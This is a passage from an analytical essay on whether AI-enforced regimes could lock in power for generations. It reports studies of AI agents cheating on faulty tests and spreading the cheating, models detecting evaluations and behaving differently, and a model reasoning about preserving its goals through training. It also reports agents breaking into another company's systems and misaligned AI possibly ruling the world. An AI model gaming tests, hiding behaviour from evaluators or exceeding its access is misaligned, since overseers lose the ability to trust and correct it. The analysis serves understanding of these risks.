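A ruler could take power before having all of this technology. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in office for ten years. They use that time to make another twenty years very likely, then use the twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each of the three periods has a 90 per cent chance of going as planned, the leaders have a 73 per cent chance of lasting all 70 years. With a 5 per cent risk of losing power every year, their chance would be about 3 per cent.

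MacAskill (2025) adds in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that leaders who at first want only to stay in power may later fix particular laws or values in place. A reader, Jacob Watts, replied that the argument seems to treat the leaders' motives as constant. People who have secured twenty years in power may quarrel, lose interest or change their minds. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, inherited a working police state and chose to loosen it.

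MacAskill's historical example is the American constitution, whose liberal values have lasted about 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". Amendments helped it last that long, so it is weak evidence that a constitution nobody could change would last as long.

### Two sceptics

MacAskill made an earlier version of his case in his book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objected that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, as do people's values within a single lifetime. Software never ages, but its purposes change and it gradually stops working properly.

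These examples show that stability takes effort, but they don't rule out a determined ruler achieving it. No firm or nation has ever been able to restore its founders from a saved copy, and the owners of software usually want it to change. Hanson also objects that one power would first have to take over the world. He thinks the only way this might happen is "foom", in which a single AI improves so fast that it soon surpasses all of humanity combined, and he doubts that foom will happen.

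Holden Karnofsky, a more sympathetic critic, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that argument. He thinks technology could remove many of the things that have upset past regimes, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters and rulers' limited knowledge of what is going on. He considers competition between societies the source of change most likely to remain. He describes himself as "far from confident", but points out that a society that has avoided lock-in many times could still fall into it later, and that a few years under rulers who wanted it might make it permanent.

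Both men are discussing periods much longer than a few generations. Hanson says that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, which is too late to help people living under a regime that lasts a hundred years.

### How obedient are AI systems in 2026?

No one has run an AI system for seventy years, but researchers have tested how well current ones follow instructions over short periods. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer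 the test expected.

Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which no work was labelled as accepted, where 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

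A ruler who relies on voting among AI copies is vulnerable if the copies can read one another's work, because a few faulty copies might persuade the rest. Those few would rarely win a vote if each copy judged alone.

The results for resets are better. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent against 32. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the spread of cheating may be avoidable.

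Vaid studied only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents broke a rule to get their work accepted, not to rebel against anyone. The equivalent in an automated state might be a surveillance system that reports a restless district as quiet because quiet reports pass inspection. Local officials already file false reports like these, and a ruler might buy the machines to avoid them.

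### Testing for loyalty

Resetting a system to a saved version is useful only if that version is loyal, which a ruler has to establish by testing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest simulating many situations, including crises in which the system could do great harm. They would treat it as a warning sign if a system tried to work out whether it was being tested, presumably so that it could behave differently.

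Some current models notice tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs of one test environment. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the model cheated in 7 per cent. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

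OpenAI found that some of its models reasoned so elaborately about their tests and training that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly as much as American models.

Better tools for reading a model's internal activity might solve this problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that testers could one day change a system's beliefs directly to make it sure nobody was testing it. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay could eventually build AGI transparent enough to check closely.

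Models can also reason about their own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, report on transcripts of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. They noticed that it sometimes considered, without being prompted, how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might make the behaviour more likely later.

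The goals the model was protecting seemed to be the ones its developers intended. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that it keeps those goals and can pursue them afterwards. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards in training.

A founder might welcome machines that protected the goals he gave them, but his successors might not, because they would have trouble giving the machines new orders or correcting a mistake in the old ones. The machines would then follow the founder's wishes rather than those of whoever was in charge.

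AI agents have also acted outside their instructions on a larger scale. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents in a security test had broken into another company's systems the month before.

None of these systems is an AGI, and nobody built them to serve a dictator. Human enforcers are also far from perfect. Several militia companies in Leipzig could muster only about half their men. A robot force in which 7 machines in 100 misbehaved would be much more dependable than that, as long as the failures were scattered.

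### The same fault in every copy

A ruler could use several different systems so that his machines would be less likely to all fail at once. But the systems might interpret his orders differently, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that this could lead to conflict between machines. They would prefer a few central interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts, but those interpreters would be an obvious target.

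Cybersecurity was already their main uncertainty, and AI has since become much better at finding weaknesses in software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly this happened. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. The company limited access to it, and trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and much weaker safeguards. In tests, simple techniques bypassed those safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

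A small group of opponents could therefore have the help of a very capable attacker. The ruler's engineers would have similar help, and once they found a flaw they could repair every machine at once. But the ruler would have to stay ahead for decades. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone finds a flaw and uses it to bring down the whole system, the order has a 47 per cent chance of lasting 75 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 93 per cent.

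Backups do not help if they all share the same flaw. The ruler might get his machines working again within a week, but a week without police could be enough for people who were ready to act. He could keep human guards for such an emergency, but he would then need their loyalty when he was weakest.

### Does AI make dictators less secure?

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues that AI will weaken authoritarian states in the long run. AI agents can attack from abroad, beyond the reach of the police. Dictators rule largely by threatening punishment, but no one can frighten or imprison a program. Nor can a program feel loyalty to a party or nation, though it can imitate it. AI will also leave such states with many redundant and disaffected citizens.

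The danger from abroad is real because hacking abilities are spreading. The arguments about punishment and loyalty are weaker. A ruler can retrain or delete a program he controls, so he doesn't need to frighten it, and imitation loyalty protects him as long as it produces the same behaviour as real loyalty. Veitch predicts that governments will be unable to align autonomous systems. If he is right, the danger is serious, but he gives little evidence for his prediction.

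Disaffected citizens pose the greatest threat to the state during the transition to automation. A half-automated state could have millions of people out of work while it still depended on human police, some of whom would have unemployed relatives. Those citizens would be much less of a threat once the police were machines too.

### When machines stop obeying

The people would not necessarily regain power if the machines proved unreliable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if nobody solves alignment and companies keep building more capable systems, misaligned AI will probably rule the world.

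The effect of a failure depends largely on when it happens and what kind it is. If machines prove unreliable before they have replaced many people, rulers will keep their soldiers and officials and still need their cooperation. The cheating and test-awareness seen in AI models in 2026 are early failures, and they give a cautious ruler good reason to delay replacing people with machines.

If the machines break down after they have taken over, enforcement will stop and people will have a chance to choose a new government. They may have to do it without electricity or food deliveries if machines were providing those too.

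If the machines kept working but pursued goals of their own, they would control the police, the factories and the power stations, and people could not threaten them by refusing to work, just as they could not have threatened the ruler. The ruler's order would end, but popular consent would still be unnecessary. A ruler who understood this risk would have a selfish reason to keep some people in the chain of command, even though they could refuse his orders.

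## Could pressure from other states bring such an order down?

Other states could still threaten a ruler whose machines never failed. They could invade, block trade, withhold particular supplies such as advanced chips, or show people a better way to live. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim in *AGI and Lock-in* only that an institution that does not dominate the world could pursue its founder's goals "until an external source stops them". Automation would weaken trade sanctions and foreign examples, which work mostly by changing what people inside a country want or will put up with, but bombs and chip shortages would affect the machines directly.

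### Conquest

Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq survived more than 12 years of United Nations sanctions, but lost Baghdad within three weeks of an American-led invasion in 2003.

Conquest has been rare in recent decades. Foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 dictators in Svolik's count for 1946 to 2008. Outside force looks more important over a longer period. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016, including democracies and colonial governments. Coups and changes steered by the people in power ended the most regimes, but wars between states and foreign interventions each seem to have ended more than popular uprisings did. Wars ended regimes in waves, especially around the Napoleonic Wars and the end of the Second World War. An order meant to last several generations might have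 to survive another such wave.

A rough calculation shows how safe a ruler might be if foreigners were the only danger left. Frantz and colleagues put a dictatorship's risk of collapse at 3.8 per cent a year. If foreign intervention causes one collapse in 19, as it did for Svolik's dictators, the risk from abroad is about 0.2 per cent a year, and the chance of surviving 75 years is 86 per cent. In a more violent century, with a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance would be 47 per cent. (Svolik counted individual dictators rather than regimes, so the first figure is only a guide.)

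Conquest also doesn't necessarily give people a government they accept. The political scientist Alexander Downes identified 120 regime changes that foreign powers imposed between 1816 and 2008. According to a PRIO review, they tended to lead to civil war, the irregular removal of the new leaders or renewed conflict with the intervening state, and the risk was greatest when the foreign power replaced only the leader. Research by Downes and Jonathan Monten, which Harvard's Belfer Center summarises, found little democratic gain on average compared with similar countries where no foreign power had imposed a change.

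### The war on Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, seven weeks after Iranian security forces started killing protesters on a large scale. The strikes killed Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader for about 37 years, and much of the senior leadership. President Trump initially hoped to topple the Islamic Republic, according to *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. These conditions made Iran a promising test of whether bombing could bring down an unpopular government.

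The government survived. The strikes had also wounded Khamenei's son Mojtaba, but he succeeded his father. Azizi (2026) writes in *Tehran Games* that Mojtaba has not appeared in public since and rules through written messages and chosen deputies. Sharifi reports in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War* that Mojtaba made six military appointments in 48 hours in August to fill the gaps in his command. He put Hossein Taeb, a cleric who had led the 2009 crackdown on protests, in charge of the Basij militia. Sleiman (2026) concludes in *The Militant Republic of Iran*, an analysis for the Institute for the Study of War, that the appointments empowered a new group of hardliners.

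The war did not unite the government's opponents, either. In June, Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026) described them as still divided and facing harsher repression. Mina (2026), in *Survival Is Not Strength*, points out that a regime can survive a war without becoming stronger or more legitimate. This also means that a government without much legitimacy can withstand very heavy bombing.

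Killing a ruler often leaves his regime in place. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) examined 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime. A change of leader was much more likely to end the regime in personalist dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments. Iran had clerics and generals ready to take over, but a ruler who kept the only key to a robot army would have no successor unless he had arranged for an AI system to take his place.

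Iran's security forces also had few critical points of failure. Militiamen lived all over the country, and other officers could replace those who were killed. An automated state would depend on data centres and power stations, which are large, fixed and easy to find. Storing copies of the software in several places would not help if too few chips survived to run it. Azizi reports that in November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that the data centres under construction in the Gulf states would be legitimate targets if the war resumed. Bombing might therefore work better against an automated state than it has against Iran.

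Nobody has sent an army to occupy Iran, so the war provides little evidence about the effects of invasion. The war may also not be over, since as of early December Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed and the US navy was blockading Iranian ports.

### Economic pressure

The two blockades have hurt both sides without forcing either to give way. In June, Pakistan brokered a memorandum to end the fighting, lift the American blockade and let ships pass safely through the strait. Iran and the United States then failed to negotiate a final settlement in the 60 days they had given themselves. On 5 December the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran would resume talks if Washington accepted its conditions, and was ready for another war if not (Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026)).

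Whether outside pressure succeeds depends on the attacker's patience as well as the target's. Naharnet's *Iran calls on US to meet its demands to end war* (2026) reports that Trump was speaking of "positive momentum" towards ending the war a week after his party lost the midterm elections. A leader who answers to voters may have to abandon a costly siege sooner than an unaccountable ruler would.

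Sanctions have a mixed record at removing governments. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, judged that 31 per cent of 80 attempts to change a regime or make a country more democratic had at least partly succeeded. Their method credits sanctions for contributing to a result even when other pressure also helped. Robert Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, examined 40 cases that an earlier edition had counted as successes, whatever the sanctions' goal, and accepted only five. He attributed many of the others to military force or the threat of it.

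When sanctions succeed, they usually do so by hurting people who can threaten the ruler, such as businessmen, officers or hungry crowds. But the ruler may decide who suffers. Saddam Hussein's government distributed food rations during the sanctions, which made ordinary Iraqis more dependent on it. If a ruler no longer needed workers or human police, their hardship would give him little reason to compromise. He would still have to worry about shortages of whatever his machines needed.

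### Chips and other supplies

In the First World War, Britain's leverage over German explosives lasted only until Germany found a substitute for Chilean nitrates. The British blockade had cut off these imports, which Germany needed for explosives and fertiliser. But German chemists had recently learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and within a year of the war's start the company BASF was turning that ammonia into nitrates on an industrial scale. Germany fought on until 1918.

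Advanced chips are harder to replace, because very few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Chinese AI companies got round American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

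*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, shows how far behind China is in AI computing capacity. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

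Chinese chips are already good enough for some purposes. The Chinese company DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, and an automated police force would mostly run models.

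Horinger's capacity would have to double almost four times to match that of Colossus 2, which would take about four years at one doubling a year, or eight at one every two years. By then the Americans would probably have something much bigger, so export controls could keep China behind for a long time. But a government does not have to lead the world in AI to control its own people. The computing needed to watch a given number of people does not grow when a rival builds a larger data centre, and its price keeps falling. Some weapons, such as Russia's autonomous drones, need very little hardware.

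An embargo also leaves existing machines running. If a tenth of a country's working chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have 59 per cent after five years and 35 per cent after ten. Control over chips therefore seems likely to give the United States leverage over China for years, perhaps a decade or two, but not for several generations.

Smaller dictatorships could remain dependent for much longer, because few countries can afford a chip industry. They would have to buy chips, models and robots from a larger power, which could refuse to send updates or spare parts. Like the communist governments that relied on Soviet troops, they might not survive if their protector stopped helping. They could turn to a second supplier, so the pressure would be much stronger if the United States and China both refused to supply them.

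### The example of other countries

More than two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to stop the departures. In 1989 tens of thousands more left through Hungary after it opened its border with Austria. Those who stayed and marched in Leipzig knew that another German state offered more freedom and higher pay.

But seeing how a richer neighbour lives doesn't always make people rebel. Most East Germans could watch West German television, though most people around Dresden could not because the signal was too weak. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this difference and found that the programmes made East Germans more satisfied with their lives and with the regime. The likeliest reason is that they were entertaining.

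Evidence from many countries suggests that neighbours have more influence. Brinks and Coppedge (2006), in *Diffusion Is No Illusion*, found that countries tend to move towards their neighbours' level of democracy. Similarly, Aidt and Jensen found that European elites extended the vote after revolutions abroad. But a dictatorship whose neighbours are mostly dictatorships would face little of this pressure, and might even move a democratic neighbour towards its own system.

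Rulers can hide foreign examples from their citizens, but the censorship may backfire. Karpa and colleagues report that when China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, some users installed software to get round the block, then used it to reach political material on other banned sites.

In a fully automated state, people might know that foreigners lived better but be unable to do anything about it. The ruler would no longer lose labour if they left, so he might let them go. Foreign examples would matter mainly if they impressed the few people who could still change the system, such as an heir or the engineers. Gorbachev began his reforms partly because he knew the Soviet economy was falling behind the West, but a machine that held its founder's goals fixed would have no reason to do the same.

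### Does repression slow invention?

Freer states might win without attacking anyone if repression made their rivals poorer and technically backward. Karpa and colleagues give the usual reasons to expect this: scientists who fear punishment avoid risky questions, censors make information slower and more expensive to find, and officials rather than researchers choose what to study. Nazi Germany damaged its science by expelling many scientists in the 1930s.

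Karpa and colleagues also thought surveillance data might make AI an exception. In 2021 they expected the United States to keep its lead if progress depended on new ideas, and China to overtake it if progress depended on data. At the time, China published more AI papers than any other country but only about as many in leading journals as Germany or Britain.

The gap has since shrunk to a few months for some abilities, as GLM-5.3's hacking skills showed. Repression has evidently not stopped China from competing. It may still have slowed the country down, but a shortage of chips could account for much of the remaining gap.

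If two economies start at the same size and one grows 1 percentage point faster each year, it will be about twice as large as the other after 75 years. Faster growth could therefore give freer states a decisive military advantage, but this would matter only if they were willing to use it. South Koreans earn roughly thirty times as much as North Koreans, yet the Kim family still rules the North. The North has nuclear weapons, and China has helped the regime survive.

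AI systems that do research could also break the link between free societies and invention. Human scientists live among other people, so a government that wants them to argue freely has to tolerate some of the conversations they have at home. The Soviet Union tried to limit this problem by housing many of its weapons scientists in closed towns. AI systems could debate anything inside a sealed data centre while the police censored everyone else. If these systems did most of the research, a country's rate of invention might depend more on its chips and electricity than on its citizens' freedom.

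Repression might still slow innovation even if AI systems do the research. Researchers need to question assumptions, so a ruler who restricted what his systems could think about, to keep their goals from drifting, would risk falling behind. If he allowed free inquiry, he would risk losing control of them. Inventions also need testing in factories, hospitals and markets, where frightened managers may hide failures. But a ruler could steal or copy what freer countries discover, as latecomers have often done, so any slowdown is unlikely to bring down a government on its own.

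### Rivalry, deterrence and world government

Competition between states may encourage the automation that makes such an order possible. Ukraine turned to ground robots because it needed to spare its soldiers in a war against a larger country. A democracy facing an automated army would have strong reasons to automate its own, and could end up with a force that one leader might turn on the public. Dictators under threat can also present repression as self-defence, as Iran did when it hunted protesters during the war.

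Nuclear weapons protect some governments from conquest. No foreign army has ever overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya gave up his weapons programme in 2003 and fell in 2011 to rebels with NATO air support. Other dictators have surely noticed the contrast. Deterrence might not last for generations, since AI could help an attacker find and destroy an enemy's missiles before they were launched. But as long as it holds, a nuclear-armed ruler who has automated his police has little reason to fear invasion.

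In Forethought's essay, MacAskill considers a world in which defence becomes permanently easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until someone invented a way past them. If invention eventually stopped with defenders ahead, no new weapon would remove their advantage. Every state could then keep its territory, and conquest would no longer cause political change.

A world government would remove outside pressure. MacAskill expects AI to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, because a short lead is worth more when progress is faster. A country six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capabilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if they double every month. Hanson's doubts about a single AI racing ahead of everyone apply here too, and the leader might be a democracy that used its power to free other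 countries. But if the dominant power had an automated government that its people rejected, no other country could remove that government.

Several rulers could also reach the same result by agreement. MacAskill describes AGI-enforced treaties, under which two countries build their military and police machines to follow the agreed terms and inspect each other's systems. He thinks such treaties would often benefit both sides by preventing war. Two dictators could also use them to guarantee each other's rule, provided each could inspect the other's machines closely enough to be sure they would follow the terms.

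## Could AI produce consent, or protect it, instead of doing without it?

A ruler whose subjects sincerely approve of him has little need for machines to control them. AI might help him win their approval by shaping what they believe. AI might also enforce an arrangement that people chose freely, such as regular elections or a ban on a weapon. Either order would have popular consent, at least at first, and might last for generations.

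A dictator needs fewer resources to rule by approval than by force. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) divides a dictator's work into finding out what people are doing, influencing how they behave and influencing what they believe. It points out that a government would not need its coercive forces if everyone always believed its account of things.

### Rule by managed information

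Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that many dictators have already moved from fear towards persuasion. Mao and Franco wanted people to know how brutal they were. Newer rulers, such as Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Vladimir Putin in Russia, tried to convince people that they were competent. They hold elections, quietly control the media and hide their violence, because open brutality would spoil that impression. Lee Kuan Yew, who pioneered the method in Singapore, once broke up a student occupation by cutting off the schools' water and electricity and telling parents that dysentery was going to spread.

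Guriev and Treisman counted political killings and prisoners under non-democratic rulers who took office after 1945 and stayed at least five years. Of those who took power in the 1980s, 62 per cent killed more than ten people a year for political reasons, compared with 28 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 per cent for the 1970s group to 16 per cent for the 2000s group. Human rights groups report abuses more thoroughly than they used to, so the real decline may have been larger.

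Educated people tend to see through this way of ruling. In Gallup polls, the highly educated are more likely than others to approve of their government in democracies, but more critical of it in dictatorships. The ruler has to censor these people or buy them off, and he keeps force in reserve. After a coup attempt in 2016, Turkey's government detained tens of thousands of people, which Guriev and Treisman think may have marked a return to open dictatorship. Some governments still rule by fear, as the killings in Iran in January 2026 showed.

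### How far can chatbots change political views?

Unlike a television broadcast, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point, and telling the model to use plenty of facts worked much better. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

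Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Right after talking to the AI, 48 per cent of people who had opposed its position now agreed with that position.

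When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage seems to come from quantity, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones, and people could hardly tell the two apart.

Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too little to distinguish from zero. A ruler would therefore have to keep talking to people. Suppose that each conversation moves someone 12.9 points and that 40 per cent of any shift remains a month later. If the effects simply added up, monthly conversations would eventually produce these shifts from the person's original view:

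just after each conversation: 12.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points

just before the next one: 21.5 × 0.4 = 8.6 points

The real figures could be lower, because people tire of the same arguments. The experiments also dealt with particular policies, on which many people have no firm view. Someone whose brother is in prison for protesting would be much harder to persuade that the government is good.

Chatbots have also shifted people's support for political candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that similar conversations moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. The participants knew that the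 AI would try to persuade them, so a real campaign might produce different results (Nature Asia, 2025).

AI persuasion can also affect behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on actions such as signing petitions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but they detected no effect on people's giving about four and a half months later.

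A chatbot that people recognise as a government mouthpiece might be less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. The British and American participants in these studies could go back to newspapers, friends and rival politicians, which may be one reason the effects faded. A population that heard only one side might stay persuaded longer, or might learn to ignore official arguments.

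### What governments put into chatbots

A government can control what chatbots tell people by regulating the companies that make them. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to pass a security assessment before they release a model to the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the foreign models at most 2.8 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The study cannot prove that regulation caused the gap in refusals, but the gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics.

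In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in the country concerned or in their political purpose. Chinese models refused more often when a request concerned China. They were also less likely to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the plan was a peaceful show of support for the government. If these refusals reflect the government's priorities, the government wants to limit even its supporters' ability to organise, because people who can organise a rally for it could later organise one against it.

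Governments also influence chatbots without trying to. AI companies train their models on text from the web, where state media is free and plentiful. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in an open collection of training data closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent.

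Waight and colleagues then trained an open model on 6,400 scripted articles. Its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. When they put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English, human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave answers more favourable to governments in the languages of places with less press freedom.

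*AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models in English and found no such pattern. Models from authoritarian countries gave no more authoritarian answers than the others. The bias may therefore appear mainly in the language of the press a government controls, but most of that government's subjects use that language. Waight and colleagues think the influence on training data has so far been unintentional. All these studies measured what chatbots write, not whether people who read it came to like their government more.

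### A population designed to agree

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers an extreme case in which a ruler produces approval by having subjects designed to give it. He expects most new minds after AGI to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. With enough technology, people might choose their children's preferences too. MacAskill thinks a future dictator's subjects would probably endorse the dictator, who would have had them designed that way. If the dictator knew for certain that they would never rebel, there would be no need to watch them.

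Some people might even make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill suggests that a political extremist could prove his loyalty by making himself unable to stop preferring his party. Once a few officials had done this, those who declined might look suspicious.

No one can yet design a person's politics. A dictator who could would still need other means to control the people already alive when he took power until they died, which could take most of a century. He would also need to be certain that the design had worked, and a designed citizen who only seemed loyal would be as hard to detect as a disloyal machine.

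### Is produced approval consent?

A designed population would willingly accept its ruler, so he would have popular consent. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to think that this consent would not give the ruler a moral right to rule. His "critical theory principle", set out in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), is that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that power produced the acceptance.

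Every state shapes its citizens to some extent. Democracies teach children to value democracy, often in compulsory schools. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams proposed separating education from manipulation by asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A student who learns why her school taught her to value democracy can read its critics and may still find good reasons to support it. A man who discovers that his chatbot was instructed to hide a famine will probably trust the government less.

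People designed to be loyal could pass this test without consenting freely. They could learn exactly how the dictator had made them loyal and be grateful to him for it, because he had removed their capacity to react in any other way. Free consent seems to require that people could have questioned the order and rejected it, which means being able to hear its opponents, discuss it with one another and refuse it without punishment. By that standard, much historical consent is doubtful too, including the acceptance that Hume described among the descendants of conquered peoples.

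The difference affects the ruler's survival only if people can find out what he has hidden. Police officers who admire him after a lifetime of propaganda may be just as loyal as officers who have weighed the alternatives. But when Gorbachev loosened censorship in the late 1980s, Soviet citizens read about Stalin's crimes in their own newspapers, and many lost faith in the party. A designed population would be safer for a ruler because its members would still support him after learning the truth.

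### Elections that nobody can cancel

Automated enforcement could also protect an order that people are free to change. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good for an institution to resist all changes except those people endorse, for example through democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an institution's enforcement machines could put down any revolt while still obeying whoever won the next election.

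When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, the National Assembly voted to lift it within hours, but only because its members and staff had held off the soldiers. Machines built to follow the constitution over the president's orders would have kept the building open for the vote. They could also stop obeying any president whose term had ended, so that leaders who lost elections would have to leave office.

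However, voters would lose the strikes and mutinies that are now their last resort against a rigged election, so they would depend on the machines' ability to recognise a fair election. The machines might have to decide who was entitled to vote, or whether a party that the courts had banned should have been on the ballot.

A majority might also vote to abolish elections. If the machines obeyed, one generation could take the vote away from all later ones. If they refused, they would be enforcing democracy against the wishes of most voters.

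A ruler who controlled every chatbot and news source could shape people's opinions, hold honest elections on time, and keep winning them. To protect free consent, machines would therefore have to protect his opponents' access to the public as well as the vote.

### A weapons ban that neither country can break

Suppose two rival countries could each build a deadly engineered virus. Both would be safer if neither did, but each fears the other will cheat. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that countries could solve such problems by jointly designing an AI system to enforce their compromise and giving it the power to do so. As with the treaties MacAskill describes, each country would have to inspect the other's machines, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally.

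A ban is easier to automate than a whole constitution. The system could judge some borderline experiments differently than its makers would have, as long as it stopped flagrant violations and interfered with very little ordinary work.

Imagine that voters in both countries approve the ban by large majorities in 2040. By 2120, almost all of them have died. What their grandchildren can do depends on who has the right to end it:

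| Who may end the ban | What later generations can do | If most people in both countries oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Obey, or try to defeat the machines | It continues |
| The two governments together | Persuade or replace both governments | It continues if either government wants it to |
| A majority of voters in each country | Vote against it | They can end it |
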